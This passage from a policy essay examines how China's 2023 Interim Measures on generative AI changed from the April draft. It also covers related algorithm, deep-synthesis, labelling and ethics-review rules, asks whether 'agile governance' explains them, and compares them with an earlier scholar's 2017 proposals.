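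This view is common among Chinese officials. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026), Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry and information technology, said the field's most significant challenge is how quickly governance must be updated.

None of this can be attributed to Li, who has no known published comment from 2021 to 2026 on agile governance, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, though there may be one in a Chinese journal or newspaper. Li's 2017 article does not use the term agile governance, and its argument only partly resembles Xue's. Li wanted supervision to continue after release because products learn in use, whereas Xue is concerned that the whole technology changes while officials are still drafting rules. Li also wanted tougher punishment and supervision of every stage, which is not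 a light-touch approach.

### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Seven agencies issued a heavily revised final version, the Interim Measures, on 13 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

| | Draft of 11 April | Final text of 13 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
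| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Services offered to the public in mainland China, with an exemption for development and use that does not involve such a service |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, where no other law sets a penalty | No fine of its own |
| Accuracy | Generated content should be true and accurate | Providers should take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
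| Unlawful output | Prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month limit |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Required before offering a service to the public | Required for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |

The exemption in Article 2 makes the biggest difference. A university can train a language model for research, or a bank can use one to summarise its own files, without coming under the measures. The measures probably do apply once the bank offers a chatbot to its customers. Providers that offer services to the public still have duties in how they train their models, so the agencies kept some regulation of development.

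Dropping the fine was a smaller concession than it looks, because Article 21 still lets the authorities punish violations under other laws. These include the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of annual turnover. Where no other law applies, the authorities can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service, which would hurt a large company far more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

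In Article 3, the agencies committed to giving equal weight to development and security. They promised supervision that is "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎), a stock phrase for giving new industries some room, and that varies by category and tier (分类分级). Under this approach, a tool for drafting birthday messages would face less strict regulation than one that gives medical advice. But the measures do not list any tiers, so a company could not have worked out from Article 3 which tier it was in. Article 16 leaves the detailed rules or guidelines to the responsible departments.

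### Agile governance or ordinary consultation?

Kawashima Fujio's (2025) Japanese paper on how China balances regulation and innovation in generative AI, *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, calls the April draft extremely control-oriented and the July text a sudden turn towards innovation. Gong (2023), in *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, reported that two Chinese scholars welcomed the result. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University saw a more flexible way of dealing with the unpredictable effects of powerful AI. Yin Ximing of the Beijing Institute of Technology argued that registration suits AI because administrative reform can't keep up with the technology, reasoning that is very close to Xue's. Gong was writing for *Science and Technology Daily*, the science ministry's newspaper, which was unlikely to seek out critics.

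The agencies' speed and the rule's "interim" label both fit Xue's description. The rule was in force within nine months of ChatGPT's release, while the European Union took about three years to move its AI Act from proposal to adoption. The AI Act is much broader, but part of Xue's point is that a narrow rule is quicker to write.

The changes between April and July are weaker evidence. Regulators in many countries soften drafts after hearing objections, so agile governance isn't needed to explain the changes. The agencies were also responding to comments on a proposal, not to experience with a rule in operation. Bureaucratic politics could explain much of the change too. The internet regulator published the draft alone, but the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which both have an interest in promoting AI, joined it in issuing the final text.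 In that text, the agencies also added the law on scientific and technological progress to the rule's legal basis.

The Interim Measures seem to have come from ordinary consultation carried out unusually fast. Revisions made after August 2023 in response to what providers and users did would be much better evidence of agile governance.

### The other rules

The agencies already had two related rules when they wrote the Interim Measures. The lawyer Li Yingli (2024), in *机遇与挑战*, a guide to legal compliance, lists all three as the documents most directly relevant to generative AI. (This is a different Li.)

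The rule on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, covers software that ranks videos, selects news or assigns orders to delivery drivers. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. The rule on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered media such as deepfakes, took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must label content that could mislead the public. Those that offer tools for editing faces or voices must tell users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited.

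A separate rule on labelling AI-generated content has applied since 1 September 2025, and the revised Cybersecurity Law has included AI since 1 January 2026. These rules overlap, so an app that generates video clips and recommends them to users could come under all of them.

This accumulation of rules is probably better evidence of agile governance than the softening of the 2023 draft. The authorities regulated one use of AI at a time and returned to labelling when they wanted more detail. But companies have to read several texts for one product.

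Ethics review differs because it covers research and development as well as finished services. General measures on ethics review in science and technology have been in force since December 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments drafted a version for AI in 2025, and the authorities issued it in April 2026 as a trial rule.

The legal scholar Zhu Yue described the draft in the *Xinmin Evening News* article. Under Article 9, organisations with the means should set up an ethics committee whose members have backgrounds in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee would guide risk assessments, follow projects throughout and train staff. Article 21 adds a second check by experts for highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. This is valuable because an organisation's own committee may find it hard to reject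 a project its employer wants.

Zhu contrasted this approach with the EU's. In the AI Act, ethical principles can inform the design of systems but must not interfere with the law, and the Act has no ethics review of this kind. The Chinese drafters wanted ethics and law to reinforce each other. If that works, the committees could give practical force to guidance like the Governance Principles, even though nobody can be fined for ignoring it.

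### The duty to avoid discrimination

Suppose a company's AI service writes weaker job references for women than for men with the same record. The second Governance Principle and Article 13 of the Ethical Norms both oppose this kind of bias, but the company could have ignored them without penalty.

Article 4 of the Interim Measures is binding. It requires providers to take effective measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data, build and improve models, and deliver the service. The article lists ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health as examples. A regulator could therefore order the company to fix its reference writer, and could suspend the service if the company refused. The 2025 draft on ethics review also listed fairness first among five points for reviewers to examine, so a committee could have caught the problem before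 release.

However, the binding duty has a large gap. If an employer builds a model to rank job applicants and keeps it for internal use, Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts the model, so Article 4 does not apply. The applicants would have to rely on other laws or on effective ethics review.

These texts may show one idea gradually becoming law, or the agencies may have responded to the same public concern about bias and discrimination. The order and wording of the texts fit the first explanation, and the Ministry of Science and Technology could have passed the idea on, since it is linked to the governance committee and co-issued the Interim Measures. But different bodies drafted the texts, and neither committee document has the list of characteristics in Article 4. The ministry's release also says that the drafters of the Ethical Norms took account of existing public concern about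 bias and discrimination, which fits the second explanation.

Article 1 of the Interim Measures cites the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress as its basis, but not the Governance Principles. That omission doesn't rule out influence, because Chinese agencies cite laws to show that they have the power to make a rule, and expert guidance doesn't give them that power. The personal information law is a better reason to doubt that the principles had influence. China's legislature adopted it in August 2021, a month before the Ethical Norms appeared, and it already required automated decisions about people to be fair. The agencies could have taken the fairness duty from that law without consulting the committee's documents.

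### Do flexible rules favour companies?

Companies may reasonably complain that they can't plan around rules that keep changing. A start-up might spend a year building a product that becomes restricted before it is finished. Terms like "effective measures" make this worse, since the company learns what counts as effective only when an official judges its measures inadequate. Xue's own remark that companies don't know what most concerns the government supports the complaint.

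Xue partly answered this in an interview on Schwarzman College's site about the release of the Ethical Norms, saying that the principles and norms gave companies a fairly clear standard and government departments a useful one. That seems optimistic, given how much the committee left undefined. A better answer is that a precise rule can be worse than a vague one if nobody can follow it. The April draft seemed to require that a language model's output always be true, which no developer could guarantee. Every provider would have been in breach, and officials could have chosen whom to punish. The July wording is vaguer, but companies can comply with it.

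Other critics might worry that flexibility favours industry. Most of the changes in the table made things easier for companies, and a regulator that sees companies as partners and depends on them for information may find it hard to refuse them. Yin told Gong that registration leaves companies free to innovate as long as they uphold trust and safety. In practice, the authorities kept more control than that suggests. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public only on 31 August 2023, after receiving official approval.

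The authorities thus remained strict about chatbots that millions of people might use to discuss politics, but relaxed the rules for laboratories and internal business tools. This suggests that the rules are most flexible where the state sees little threat to its control of information, not that the state favours industry in general. The level of that threat is a poor guide to where people might be treated unfairly.

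### Li's proposals and the rules in force

Of Li's proposals, the one for supervision has the closest counterpart in the later binding rules. Li wanted the state to oversee the whole process, from design to use. Under the Interim Measures, providers have duties concerning training data and must handle complaints once a service is running. Article 19 also lets officials inspect a service and require the provider to explain its data and algorithms. But the Measures cover only generative AI services offered to the public, while Li wanted one national system for AI in general. In 2025, Liu and Yang were still recommending a framework for the whole chain, from prevention to remedies.

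China has done part of what Li asked on legislation. Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes the provider legally responsible as the producer of online content. Li also wanted the law to settle rights and liabilities across the important applications of AI, and that remains unfinished. In the speech *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) said that AI needs institutions such as liability for failures in healthcare and autonomous driving, much as early cars needed traffic laws and insurance. China also has no general AI law, though *中國人工智能立法* (2026), published in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, noted that the country had committed to more research on AI legislation and to drafting a law.

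Li's recommendation for certification has the weakest counterpart in the later binding rules. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment, but only for services that can sway public opinion. Li wanted strict reliability tests, which matter as much for a warehouse robot as for a chatbot. Nine years after Li's recommendation, Xue's speech included auditing and certification among the institutions AI needs.
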